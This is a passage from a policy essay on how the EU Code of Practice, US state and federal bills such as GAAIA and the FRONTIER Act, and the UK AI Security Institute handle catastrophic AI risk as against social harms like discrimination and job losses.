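The first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, covered social change more fully than later versions did. Its entry on manipulation included loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". But it listed economic stability and human agency only among the risks that signatories could choose to add. No version included job losses on the compulsory list, so the later dispute was about discrimination and other fundamental rights, and hardly about work or wealth.

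The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published that December, narrowed the entry on manipulation and moved automated AI research under loss of human oversight. It also gave the criteria for choosing risks, which were whether a harm could happen fast, whether people could reverse it, whether a few actors could cause it on a large scale, and whether a model's developer could assess it. Slow social changes fit most of these criteria poorly, though they may be hard to reverse. Still, this draft would have required developers to at least consider risks to economic stability and human agency, which the first draft had left to their discretion.

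On 11 March 2025 (CADE, *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025), the Commission released the third draft of the code, which started the dispute. The draft moved discrimination to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration", along with other threats to fundamental rights and the spread of child sexual abuse material.

The Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, described the move's practical effects a week later in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Developers had to define levels of risk, including an unacceptable one, only for the risks on the selected list. Outside assessors would check the risks that a developer had identified, but had no duty to look for any it had missed.

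### The drafters' reasons and their critics

The drafters wrote that the risks they had moved were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", and cited EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. This is a reasonable version of the general argument that each harm should be handled by whoever can best prevent it, but it holds only if the other laws cover the harm.

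CDT reviewed the relevant EU laws and found gaps. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. Data protection authorities decide case by case whether data protection law covers a model. Under the AI Act itself, a product built on a powerful model may not count as high-risk.

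Suppose a small company builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model. The tool is high-risk, so the company must manage its risks, but only those it can reduce through its own design or by giving users technical information. It cannot retrain the underlying model. Under the third draft, it would also have had no right to learn what the model's developer had done to detect bias in the training data. CDT concluded that the draft put the whole burden on the companies least able to bear it. CDT did not mention an older remedy, EU equality law, which prohibits employers from rejecting people because of their ethnic origin, whatever software they use. But rejected applicants seldom learn that a model ranked them or which model it was.

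The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models to car engines. Its director argued that governments set safety standards for the engine rather than relying only on the certification of each car built around it. The comparison suits bias that a model learned in training, but it works less well when an employer introduces bias by telling a fair model to prefer local applicants in a town where few immigrants can afford to live.

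*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) is a letter from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the children's rights group 5Rights, the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 and others. According to the letter, another reason for the draft's approach was that supporters wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks made no serious attempt to address human rights or child abuse material, which would mean the draft had copied an omission from the companies it was supposed to regulate.

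The drafters also relied on the definition's first condition, which they took to mean that a risk must result from high-impact capabilities. In their view, ordinary discrimination does not. CDT objected that this added a second capability test, since the duty already applied only to the most capable models. It also cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. The research covers one kind of bias in one dialect, but it undermines the assumption that discrimination is unrelated to capability.

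In late March, the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act and a representative of the Spanish presidency, which had negotiated for the member states, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They insisted that they had never meant to make assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy optional. According to *Civil society's urgent warning*, they argued that systemic risks were already significant by definition and needed no further narrowing. They believed the drafters had confused the test for which models the Act covers with the rules on which risks developers must assess.

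The negotiators had a point about Article 51, where high-impact capabilities are used to identify models. Their argument is less convincing for Article 3, where the same phrase is part of the definition of the risk. The drafters did not invent that condition, though they chose to read it strictly. The negotiators' letter is useful evidence of what they meant, but it was written after the law passed and cannot amend it.

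Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, objected to what the list still included. Its *EU AI Act* (2025) complained that the third draft kept two of the "most problematic" categories of systemic risk while weakening transparency, a combination it thought would be bad for smaller organisations. Any list would have disappointed someone, and because the code was voluntary, it also needed companies willing to sign it.

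### The final Code and a model with two faults

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, the date that one of its vice-chairs gives in an unofficial online edition, Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025). The text of the relevant part, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, kept the four compulsory risks and called them "specified" systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
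- loss of control;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large and sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, when it targets large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The chapter replaced the optional list with a process. Developers must list the risks that their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and must draw on examples that include discrimination, damage to public mental health, threats to economic security and the concentration of power. They then analyse each risk and decide whether it is systemic. A systemic risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. The critics therefore secured a duty to consider the wider risks, but developers can exclude those that don't meet this condition.

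Suppose a developer that has signed the Code is about to release a frontier model in the EU and has two worrying test results. In the first test, the model talked to volunteers about a referendum for several weeks, identified what each one feared, and changed more minds than professional campaigners. In the second, it ranked otherwise identical job applications and put those with Romani surnames lower.

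The first result concerns a specified risk, so the developer must investigate it further. It must describe how someone could use this ability at scale, run more tests, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also have defined measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. One tier might be persuading people as well as a skilled campaigner does, and the next doing so without their noticing any attempt. The developer then allows a margin for whatever its tests missed. If the risk is still unacceptable, it must not release the model as it stands. It could train the model to refuse to campaign, or offer it only to vetted customers, but would then have to assess the risk again.

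The developer must also justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model. It must update the report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable, unless little has changed.

The second result, about surnames, starts on the longer list of risks. The Code mentions both non-discrimination and "discriminatory bias", so the developer cannot ignore this result. The developer has to consider whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and might test several smaller models in the same way to find out.

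If the bias grows as models become more capable, the developer could reasonably call the risk systemic, provided that it is also significant and could spread through many products. The risk would then go through nearly the same process as manipulation and could also block the release. The one concession is that if tiers don't suit a risk outside the four, the developer may use another standard, such as a maximum difference in ranking between groups.

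If a much weaker model has exactly the same bias, the developer could conclude that the risk is not systemic, and the final Code would then not require it to reduce the bias before release. The developer must still report how it looked for risks of this type, and the AI Office can challenge that account. Apart from that, dealing with the bias is left to the companies that build recruitment tools on the model and the employers who buy them.

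The drafters allowed another standard for risks that tiers suit badly, which weakens the case for leaving discrimination off the compulsory list. Tiers suit dangerous abilities, which a model can lack today and gain next year, but they suit bias badly because most models already have some. The drafters could therefore have kept discrimination compulsory and applied the other standard to it. The remaining obstacle was the wording of the definition.

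The two results are closer after release, because a developer may have to report a harm that the Code did not require it to prevent. A developer must tell the AI Office within 15 days of learning that its model was involved in a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, whether or not the developer had classified discrimination as a systemic risk. The deadline is also 15 days for serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, but it is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

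### Enforcement in late 2026

The Act imposed duties on model developers from 2 August 2025 but gave the Commission no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and call on developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

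Because of these powers, the meaning of "specific to" has practical consequences. When the final Code came out, a Commission press release quoted by ASIS International listed risks to fundamental rights, along with weapons and loss of control, as systemic risks that developers must assess. On the same day, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter asked the Commission to state that it would enforce these obligations only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. A developer could cite the chairs' request to justify ruling out discrimination as a systemic risk, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could dispute that by citing the press release. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can make the final decision on which reading is correct.

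The chairs wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, but they warned that hundreds of models might cross the single 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold or adding measures of capability. Either change would help keep the duty on companies at the frontier, but would do little about social harms that depend on how many people use a model, since employers may decide far more job applications with a cheap, mediocre model than with the best one. The chairs also supported a proposal to enlarge the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, within a team of 200 for the whole Act.

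The timetable for the rules on high-risk uses has been less certain. Most of these rules were also due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. The guidance on which systems count as high-risk was late too. The law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* shows that, as of 19 May 2026, the Commission had only just published draft guidelines.

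The postponement affects the drafters' argument that other chapters of the Act would deal with discrimination. Under the proposed dates, the Commission could fine the developer over the referendum test from August 2026, but the Act would not require the company that built a recruitment tool on the same model to check for bias against Romani applicants until sixteen months later.

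## The United States: laws on catastrophe and an attempt at a broader bill

American legislators have mostly written a new law for each AI problem instead of one broad Act like the EU's. Nearly all of these laws come from the states, because Congress had not passed a general law regulating AI by early December 2026.

### State laws, one subject at a time

California, New York and Illinois each have a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. California's SB 53 was the first, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* sets out its main duties. Before a developer releases or modifies a frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's capabilities and the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. It must give employees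 a confidential way to raise safety concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (AISMA, also called SB 315) are similar. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both give developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also requires an outside audit. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and count only deaths, injuries or property damage that arise from a single incident. A developer can comply with all of them without considering how its model will affect jobs, elections or the courts.

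The states deal with social harms in other laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) lists several. Texas bans building AI systems meant to generate child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes. Idaho is one of many states with a law on chatbots and child safety, and California has privacy rules for automated decisions. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a new Connecticut law that requires employers announcing a mass layoff to tell the state's Labor Department whether it is related to their use of AI. A state attorney general may enforce both these laws and those on catastrophe, but the texts, duties and thresholds are separate, much as in Varland.

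One federal document, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, covered both concerns. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and told officials to study AI's effects on workers. It joined the concerns mainly at the level of strategy, since most of it instructed federal agencies. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Joining the concerns at that level alone is weak because a new president can revoke a strategy set by executive order.

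### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA), which attempted to address catastrophic AI risk and AI-driven social change in one statute. The draft ran to 269 pages. The consultancy ML Strategies lists its four titles as frontier AI governance; workforce; cybersecurity; and research, development and international cooperation.

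On catastrophic risk, GAAIA borrowed heavily from the state laws. The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and hire independent auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, would license the auditors and write detailed rules. Bullock notes that the draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, about ten times its budget at the time.

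The draft's other provisions included AI education in schools, better data on how AI affects the labour market, and a national resource to give researchers access to AI tools. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the sponsors had incorporated several existing bipartisan bills, on subjects from fraud to the energy efficiency of data centres. Some of the draft's breadth therefore came from measures that already had supporters in both parties.

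The strongest provision on social change would require employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a "substantial factor". The notice would name the AI system, estimate the share of job losses it had caused, and describe any retraining the employer had offered beforehand. Employers would have to make roughly the same estimate for their own layoffs that the Bank of Korea could not make for a whole economy. A firm knows more about its own decisions than a central bank does, but it also has reasons to blame weak demand rather than AI.

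GAAIA put both concerns in one bill but kept their duties and thresholds separate. It was also stricter on frontier developers than on employers. A frontier developer would face auditors, federal rules and daily fines, while most of the provisions on work were for gathering information or teaching skills, and an employer that gave proper notice could still dismiss all its staff.

Early critics said the draft demanded too little of developers and took too much power from the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's view that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and Bullock quotes a commission of House Democrats as saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Neither complaint was that the bill should have left out schools or layoffs.

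### What the narrower bill counts as a catastrophe

On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a shorter bill with five original cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, omitted the workforce title, the education measures and the layoff notices. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes it as an updated version of GAAIA's "Commerce-focused portions". That wording suggests that the rest may have been left out because it belonged to other committees or departments, rather than because anyone had decided to separate the two concerns.

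The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places developers in three tiers, each with its own duties as well as those of the tiers below:

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year |
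| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in three years | Pay a licensed outside body to assess whether its safety measures are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The interaction argument clearly supports only one kind of shared text, a law on catastrophe that also limits emergency powers, and these provisions come close to that.

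Nearly all these duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that is not publicly available;
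- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill's thresholds are quite low. Fifty deaths is the toll of a bad plane crash, whereas Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about events with over a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. The bill's threshold is 20,000 times lower for deaths and 100 times lower for losses. Its ratio of losses to casualties is also more sensible, at $20 million per casualty compared with $100,000 per death in Saeri and colleagues' thresholds.

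A social harm can therefore be thousands of times worse than the bill's threshold and still fall outside its definition, because it did not come from a single incident of a listed kind. Suppose a popular chatbot encourages suicidal users to kill themselves, and 60 of them do so over a year. Those are 60 separate incidents, and encouraging suicide is not on the list. If a million bookkeepers lose their jobs to AI, the lost wages may far exceed $1 billion, but no model has attacked anything or escaped anyone's control. A stock market crash doesn't count by itself either, because the bill excludes falls in share prices from property losses.

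The definition also leaves out most of the harder cases. A model that sways an election injures nobody and destroys no property, and gradual disempowerment involves no incident. A president who used AI systems to seize power might well cause more than 50 deaths, but machines that follow a president's orders have human oversight. The bill also exempts risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", and such a president would claim that the orders were lawful.

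GAAIA's definition of catastrophic risk may at first have been slightly wider than the state laws'. The Future of Privacy Forum noticed that it did not require a single incident, so a series of smaller harms might together have counted as a catastrophe. In July the sponsors restored that requirement, which the state laws also contain.

The standard that the outside assessors apply also excludes job losses, though less obviously. They must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Cheaper bookkeeping could count as a benefit, but the clerk's lost job could not count against the model, because it isn't a catastrophic risk. A model that did great damage to employment could therefore pass more easily than one with no benefits. This exclusion is harmless if someone else is responsible for the clerk, so its effect depends largely on what the states are still allowed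 to do.

### What the states would lose

If a federal law preempts state rules on more harms than it regulates itself, some harms may be left with no rule. Narrowing what the law regulates can then leave more harms without one, unless its preemption also narrows.

For three years, GAAIA would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defined development as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. States could still have regulated what happened after deployment.

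Many problems that appear when people use a model are fixed in training. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The law is written to regulate a product on sale, but if a company can comply only by retraining its model, a court might decide that it regulates development. Bullock thinks this reading is likely and cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had banned the sale of certain pig meat, while federal law prevented states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it effectively regulated how they operated.

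The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would block only new state obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. It expressly leaves states free to protect children, to apply civil rights and privacy law to the use of AI, and to decide how their own agencies buy and use it, including whether a benefits office can let a model decide its cases.

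| State measure | Under GAAIA | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE and AISMA | Blocked for three years, with similar federal duties in their place | Blocked with no end date, with similar federal duties in their place |
| Texas's ban on developing AI to make child abuse material | Almost certainly blocked, in Bullock's view | Stays in force |
| Idaho's law on chatbots | Might be blocked | Stays in force |
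| Connecticut's rule on layoff notices | Stays in force alongside a stricter federal notice | Stays in force with no federal notice |

The general worry about preemption applies less to the last row. An employer's duty to its staff doesn't regulate the development of a model, so neither text would have displaced it. The state protections most at risk from GAAIA concerned children, privacy and automated decisions. Workers would have lost little from its preemption, but when the sponsors narrowed the bill, they removed a federal right to notice for workers from it.

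The FRONTIER Act doesn't remove the gap entirely. Its clause on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", not only those involving frontier models or catastrophic risks. The clause might therefore stop a state from requiring developers of a mental health chatbot for adults to report failures of its safeguards, even if the model was too small for the federal reporting duty to apply.

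### One-to-one preemption and its critics

Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thought GAAIA contained the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but would do more harm than good if Congress passed it as written. Bullock instead wanted one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would replace state laws on catastrophic risk audits, transparency and incident reporting with strong federal equivalents and leave everything else to the states.

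The argument for giving up the state laws is that states cannot do this job well. Under AISMA, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and the state has no explicit power to write rules about who may audit or how. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being undemanding. California has a similar problem, because a company can comply with SB 53 by publishing very little. Elon Musk has often warned that superintelligence could end humanity, but his company xAI published only a bare framework, and the state had no realistic way to demand more. A federal department with experience of complex rules could set minimum standards and withdraw lax auditors' licences.

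Bullock also argues that delay is harmful. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The government had improvised a licensing system from powers meant for other purposes, and it gave the company no hearing. Bullock expects officials to keep dealing with frontier models this way if there is no statute.

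Bullock argues against broad preemption because child safety laws have powerful supporters, who have no reason to give them up for a bill that does nothing for children. Broad preemption would also block laws that states had not yet written. Bullock expected the risks to become harder to deny between 2027 and 2029, when states would be ready to pass stronger laws than they could in 2026.

Widening the federal law to protect children too could also address the political point. Members of Congress had already introduced five chatbot bills that could have supplied the text. The sponsors narrowed the preemption instead. Trahan's office says they did so over seven weeks of discussions with outside groups. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed GAAIA because its preemption reached too far, then backed the new bill. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute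 also welcomed the narrower preemption and the stronger auditing, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional press releases.

Some critics reject the trade even on one-to-one terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected that the bill would override state safeguards. Critics in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* had said that GAAIA replaced a state floor with a federal ceiling, which is also true of the FRONTIER Act within its three areas. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, called displacing named state laws a bold bet when the federal replacement might not survive review.

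Bullock's own argument leads to another objection. State AI laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones, so a federal law that is good enough for 2026 could block better ones for a long time. GAAIA's preemption would have ended after three years, but the FRONTIER Act's has no end date. The officials who run the scheme could raise the computing and revenue thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the federal duties to them. States might be able to regulate these models, since the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models, but a court would have to decide that. Ending the preemption after three or five years would answer most of this objection with little downside.

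The effectiveness of the federal duties also depends on how well the Commerce Department enforces them. Bullock observes that Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, had generally been sceptical about AI safety. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would appoint the official who supervises the auditors and would alone decide whether to suspend a model.

Others want more preemption. According to Capitol Releases, Representative Scott Peters supported the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". But a developer that has to retrain its chatbot for Idaho and follow California's privacy rules on automated decisions would still face a patchwork. The narrow clause therefore gives companies much less than they hoped to get from the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025. The moratorium offered almost no federal rules in return, and the Senate voted 99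 to 1 to remove it.

Narrowing the bill also made it weaker on catastrophe, because the FRONTIER Act drops GAAIA's whistleblower protection. GAAIA protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law, which Bullock thought too weak because it did not cover reports of serious but legal dangers. Under the FRONTIER Act, an employee could lose their job for sending the government a confidential incident report. Both Americans for Responsible Innovation and the forum post criticized the lack of protection.

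### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The House was slow to act on any of this. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add language on containing AI systems. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor.

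Senators had their own proposals. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, offered a framework that, like the FRONTIER Act, addressed catastrophic risks. The Senate draft reported in September, like GAAIA, would have overridden states' AI laws. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were meanwhile demanding a vote on their own AI bill.

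The White House preferred voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as part of an accord President Trump had announced in September. The audits resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no statutory fine. The accord also cannot displace state laws such as SB 53 and Idaho's chatbot law.

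Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, and two senators' plans for the next Congress again addressed the two sets of concerns together. In a letter of 19 November, John Hickenlooper asked the candidates for Senate majority leader for a plan on "affordability, accountability, and AI safety" and proposed a select committee on AI (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, answered with a programme that covers independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers, the cost of data centres and export controls. He also wanted a new committee, a joint one with the House, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). Each plan amounts to a single strategy for both sets of concerns, with several bills to follow.

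| Measure | Concerns covered | Level of joining | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | Both | Mainly strategy | Revoked in January 2025 |
| State laws | Each law covers one | None, apart from some shared enforcers | In force or due to take effect |
| GAAIA | Both | Legal text | A discussion draft that led to a narrower bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophe | None | Introduced, not passed |
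| White House accord | Safety controls within companies | None | Voluntary, with first deadlines at the end of December |
| Hickenlooper's and Van Hollen's plans | Both | Strategy | Proposals for the next Congress |

If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the bill will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and could change its scope. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how to legislate.

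### Whether scope decided any bill's fate

If a joint bill exposes each half to the other's opponents, the FRONTIER Act, which dropped the social provisions, should have done better than GAAIA. In one sense it did, because it won over groups that had opposed the draft. But its sponsors had also narrowed the preemption, strengthened the audits and added emergency orders. Public Knowledge had objected to the preemption in June, and Trahan's office credits the narrower version for the group's support. None of the bill's new supporters is on record as saying that layoff notices had been the obstacle.

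The narrow bill also failed to become law in 2026, which gives no support to the idea that removing jobs and schools made it easier to pass. Scope may still have mattered, since five months is a short time for any major bill.

Other narrow bills have advanced unevenly. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that by August the Senate had passed a bill to let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make them, but a bill against deceptive AI-generated material about election candidates had only been introduced. Both bills deal with a single social harm, so narrow scope cannot explain the difference, which may reflect how much the parties disagree about elections.

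How much a bill demands of companies seems to matter more. When GAAIA appeared, Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that the White House had been sceptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing company practice became law.

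In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to keep the ability to shut their models down. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish what they are doing. The same state senator introduced both bills, and both dealt only with catastrophe. Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. But SB 53's scope is limited in much the same way, so scope can't have been the decisive objection. Industry opposition to the stricter duties is a likelier explanation.

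A little evidence supports a different worry about joining the concerns, that the more dramatic one takes most of the attention. Hickenlooper's letter describes young people who are losing access to entry-level jobs and families worried about rising energy bills. Its specific proposals cover outside evaluation, cyberattacks, biological risks, company accountability, competition and a possible ban on AI systems that improve themselves, none of which would help a trainee find work. One senator's letter proves very little, but GAAIA's provisions on work were also much weaker than its provisions on catastrophe, and the work provisions were the ones its sponsors dropped.

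Congress could properly test the effect of scope by considering two bills with the same developer duties and preemption clause, only one of which included GAAIA's layoff notices. As of early December 2026, nobody had proposed such a pair.

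## The United Kingdom: a specialised institute and no general AI law

The United Kingdom also had no general AI law in early December 2026, but its ministers had assigned the two concerns to different institutions. The AI Security Institute, a government body, studies the most dangerous things that frontier models can do, though its original remit was much wider. Regulators of data protection, equality and particular industries apply older laws to most other concerns about AI.

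### An institute for both concerns

The government founded the institute as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four priorities for its early tests: abilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers, the strength of safeguards, loss of control, and "societal impacts". The last included psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination, and damage to democracy and to trust in institutions. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* also said the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

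The department recognised that tests before release would miss some social effects, so it planned to study these partly after release, using incident reports and data on how people used the systems. In an early progress report, the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, would lead the work on societal impacts, which shows that it had begun to staff this part of its remit.

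In the foreword, the minister warned that AI could change labour markets faster than any earlier technology and concentrate unaccountable power in a few hands, but neither was among the priorities for testing.

The institute could advise but not give orders. The department stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Catastrophic risk and AI-driven social change therefore shared a team of experts but no legal text, regulator or duty, so they were joined at most at the level of strategy.

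### What ministers removed in 2025

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

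The AI Security Institute's remit changed less than its new name suggests. Two of the six risk areas in *Our Research Agenda*, published after the renaming, still concern society. "Societal resilience" covers risks that arise from the widespread use of frontier systems and their interaction with the economy and society. "Human influence" covers manipulation and deception.

| Subject | Priority for tests in 2023? | After February 2025? |
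|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, under "autonomous systems" |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes, under "human influence" |
| Democracy and trust in institutions | Yes | Probably, under "societal resilience" |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No |
| Freedom of speech | No | No |
| Jobs | No, only a mention in the foreword | Possibly, under "societal resilience" |

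Bias and discrimination were therefore the main subjects that ministers removed. Freedom of speech had never been on the list.

Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, writing that the change matched what the public expected of such a body and that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. He also argued that scientists should not settle political questions, saying in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the staff were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

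This last reason resembles the general argument for keeping widely supported work on catastrophe out of ordinary political disputes. It is a good reason not to let the institute define discrimination. But Parliament had already done that in equality law, and the institute could measure whether a model ranks job applicants differently by ethnic group without deciding which differences are unlawful.

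Kyle also insisted that the work would not change. His statement to Parliament described security risks as the priorities that the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, agreed. Security may well have received most of the effort from the start, but the 2023 paper had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination as subjects for testing.

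Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias in other ways. Its Fairness Innovation Challenge supported work on solutions to discrimination, and its work on AI assurance was meant to help the economy adopt AI safely and responsibly. As he described them, neither would test frontier models for bias before release. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who doubted that the government still had a plan for the harms it had once promised to tackle through its own institute.

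Less than a month later, the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice removed discrimination from their compulsory list for a similar reason. The British decision is better evidence for the scarce-attention argument than any survey of newspaper readers, because a public body with both concerns in its remit kept the catastrophic risks and lost a social one. But it is only one case, and ministers may have wanted to avoid a political argument about bias more than to save staff time.

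### Older laws and many regulators

Suppose a warehouse buys software that flags slow workers for discipline, and it wrongly flags a woman whose disability makes her slower at one task. She may have a claim under equality law, and data protection law may give her rights over the information the software used. But she first has to find out that software was involved. If she does, her employer may say that it can't inspect the model, and the developer's contract may put the liability on the employer.

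The Joint Committee on Human Rights describes these weaknesses in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It heard of software that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and of profiling that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic prisoners. It found that the existing law was "patchy and confused", that no single body coordinated the many regulators, and that developers were too free to pass liability on to less powerful organisations that use their systems. The committee wanted responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm, which is also the strongest argument for setting different duties for different harms.

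In its 14 September report, the committee asked for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. It focused on equality, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy. It also briefly acknowledged that the government had taken important steps on national security risks, which is the kind of work the institute does.

### The argument over a bill

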